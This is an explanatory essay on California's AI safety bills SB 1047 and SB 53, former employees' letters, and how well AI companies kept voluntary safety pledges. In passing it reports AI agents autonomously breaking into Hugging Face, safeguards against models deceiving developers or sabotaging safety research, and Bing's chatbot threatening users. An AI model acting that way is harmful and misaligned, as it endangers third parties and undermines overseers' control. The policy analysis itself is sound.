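In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He did not defend voluntary pledges, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He also rejected the argument that only Congress should act, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

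Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were changing.

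In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that the governor had said in his veto message that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill, and that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, because a law based on risk would cover some small models and exempt some uses of large ones. But where a model is used matters less for catastrophic misuse than for harms like bias in hiring, because a model that can help design a virus is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot. Computing power was a rough measure of that kind of ability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

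Newsom was right about that problem, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, did not solve it. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 would have let state officials change the computing threshold starting in 2027, while SB 53 only lets them recommend changes to the legislature.

### What SB 53 made compulsory

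After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". SB 53 enacted much of what the report recommended. The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report on the risks of each new model and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make materially misleading statements about any of this. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations.

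| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety measures | Reasonable care, which a court could judge | The company's own framework |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

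SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, as Senator Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. In the bill's last weeks in the legislature, amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and reduced the $10 million maximum penalty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

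Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law lets the state designate federal rules that could offer a similar way to comply, and OpenAI welcomed that provision after Newsom signed the bill.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier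 AI* (2026).

### The first tests of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that they applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, who had moved to the SB 1047 co-sponsor Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him.

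The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Still, under SB 53 a court could overrule OpenAI's interpretation of its own words and impose a fine, whereas OpenAI would have had the final say on what a voluntary pledge meant. But a law that holds companies to their own wording also gives them a reason to write vaguely. SB 1047's reasonable-care standard would have been harder to avoid through vague wording, because a court could have examined the precautions themselves.

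The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials had concluded SB 53 did not require the break-in to be reported. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a narrowing of this kind among the late amendments. SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident in which a model acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. That would probably have covered the break-in, though a report would not have prevented it.

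On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

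If Bonta wins on those grounds, it will support the critics' claim that existing law applies to careless developers. But he sued almost four months after the attack became public. He is also asking a judge to decide what safeguards OpenAI should have had, with less guidance from the legislature than SB 1047 would have given.

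## What company employees said, and whether pledges were kept

Wiener and the co-sponsors based their argument mostly on incentives and the record of other industries. Some former employees of the companies also supported the bill, and two said they had seen a company break its own safety rules.

### The letter from two former OpenAI employees

On 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI came out against SB 1047, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems".

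They wrote that AI developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in the White House and Seoul commitments. In their view, the bill differed mainly in forcing companies to show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and holding them accountable if they weren't. They also thought OpenAI's opposition to the bill cast doubt on the strength of its commitments, though a company can sincerely keep a promise and still oppose making it law. Their list of OpenAI's alleged lapses deserves more attention.

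The best-documented employee complaint concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had demanded they give up the right to ever criticise it, or risk losing millions of dollars in equity they had already earned. Vox had reported on these agreements that spring, and OpenAI relaxed its policy after a public outcry, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

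They also alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India too early, "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They linked to a June 2024 New York Times article, but Kokotajlo was himself a source for it. Microsoft, which had tested the model in its Bing search engine, first denied the story but later confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

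They contrasted OpenAI's claim of "strict internal security controls" with a major breach that the New York Times had reported in July 2024. They added that OpenAI had fired a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, partly for raising security concerns. This was Aschenbrenner's own account, and OpenAI disputed it. Journalists had published conversations in which Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users, so nobody disputed that it had done so.

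None of these episodes clearly broke a voluntary commitment. The Indian test, the Bing conversations and the breach all happened before the White House commitments of July 2023, and those commitments did not cover exit agreements. But they do support the related claim that a company can depart from its own rules without the public knowing until an employee or a reporter reveals it.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also quoted Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than humans. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team's experience is the closest thing in the letter to a broken pledge. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised to give the team's work 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and Fortune reported after Leike left that the team had never received that much.

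OpenAI objected to the letter's "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*, which also reported the company's preference for federal rules. This response addressed the charge that OpenAI was insincere about regulation, but not the alleged lapses. The letter was also advocacy, and the bill's campaign published it on its website as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

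### Why a broken pledge is hard to report

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that if a company is doing something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know". But existing law mainly protected whistleblowers who reported a violation of state law, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explained. Breaking a voluntary pledge usually does not violate any law.

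Suppose an engineer discovers that a company has run only half of the biological tests it promised. If the tests were voluntary, the engineer may have no illegal act to report, and the company may be able to fire or sue someone who reveals the omission. SB 1047 would have made testing a legal duty and protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection would have covered only disclosures to officials, which Saunders and Kokotajlo considered a fair balance with the companies' need to protect trade secrets.

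Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a similar argument in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an 18 June hearing, opens with a passage from the letter about risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The legislature expanded the bill's whistleblower protections on the committee's recommendation.

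In signing the June letter, Kokotajlo and Saunders asked the companies to commit voluntarily to letting employees criticise them and raise concerns without retaliation, and less than three months later they were asking for a law.

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Markup that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues. That may have been true by August 2024, but OpenAI had relaxed its exit agreements only after the press found out about them.

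SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), and it depends on them more than SB 1047 would have because it doesn't require a yearly audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

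But whistleblowers can only report what they know. If OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, no employee could have warned the state during the attack.

### The September letter to Newsom

On 9 September 2024, the day the bill reached Newsom's desk, a much larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI urged him to sign it. Tech.co counted 113 signatories, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported about 120.

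The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

The signatories made a different argument from the one Saunders and Kokotajlo had made in August. They said testing was feasible, which bears more on Lofgren's objection about missing standards. They did not accuse any company of breaking a promise or say that pledges were unreliable. People who build and study the models were well placed to say whether companies could test them, although a feasible test can still miss a danger.

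The best-known signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google. Other signatories included Leike, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. Saunders and Kokotajlo signed both letters, so the two are not entirely independent.

Thirty-seven of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, counted 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Their signatures probably matter most, because they were publicly contradicting their employers. Anthropic's staff risked less, because Amodei had already written to Newsom in the bill's favour. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had endorsed the bill.

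The letter does not show what most employees thought. Its signatories chose themselves, and they made up fewer than 2 percent of the staff at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, each of which had well over a thousand employees. Some who didn't sign may have opposed the bill, while others may have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs. Even some signatories kept their names private. Former employees could speak more freely, but people who leave a company over safety are likely to be more critical of it than those who stay.

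The co-sponsors slightly overstated the letter in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among the bill's supporters without mentioning that some had left those companies.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, also supported the bill, but for reasons that did not depend on whether the company had kept its promises. He said he was grateful to OpenAI and that it had never asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In his post *In Support of SB 1047*, he argued that the bill asked for very little and would help most if the dangers of AI grew gradually enough for governments to respond. In a comment below the post, he added that a developer should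 be liable if it cut corners on its own safety plan and caused a disaster.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Employees mostly know about their own company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a comparison across the industry. It scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

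The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 specific items, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company scored 1 on an item if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every item independently, using documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

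The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple, which had had much less time, came last with 13 percent. The leading developers therefore did considerably better than the average suggests, and they are the companies that SB 1047 was mainly about. (xAI had not signed.)

The results for individual promises varied even more.

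| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
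| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or good for business. As Wang and colleagues note, companies already benefit commercially from describing what their models can do. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. This is roughly what one would expect if commercial incentives shaped companies' behavior more than the pledges did.

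A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security develop few models of their own. But for each security item, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

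The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also excluded leaks and press reports, so Saunders and Kokotajlo's allegations could not have lowered OpenAI's score, which was the highest.

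Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges had changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without them. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

Two earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. On the commitments' first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done and heard back from six. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was also critical, although several people told Transformer that the pledges were a good first step. They said voluntary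 commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see how a rule might work before making it compulsory.

### Late reports and rewritten policies

The companies' record since the end of 2024 is also mixed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in the days before the February 2025 deadline they had accepted in Seoul. xAI published a draft by then, missed its own May deadline for a finished version, and released one in August. Senator Wiener's office credited several developers with leading safety practices when it argued for SB 53 that year.

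Reports on individual models were less dependable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limitations. Google said the first release had been experimental, but the public was already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, so OpenAI may have kept to their wording. But under a voluntary commitment, the company itself decides whether a model is powerful enough to be covered.

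Changes to the safety policies themselves are stronger evidence for the sponsors' view. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even with these limits, the change made OpenAI's safety requirements depend partly on what its competitors did.

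In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its 2023 policy, which was to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The company said that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new version added a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's explanation is close to Hendrycks's argument about competition, and the company may have been right that pausing alone would do little good. If so, a responsible company could have good reason to break the original pledge. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it, and SB 53 would not have prevented the change, since it only requires a company to publish and explain such a change.
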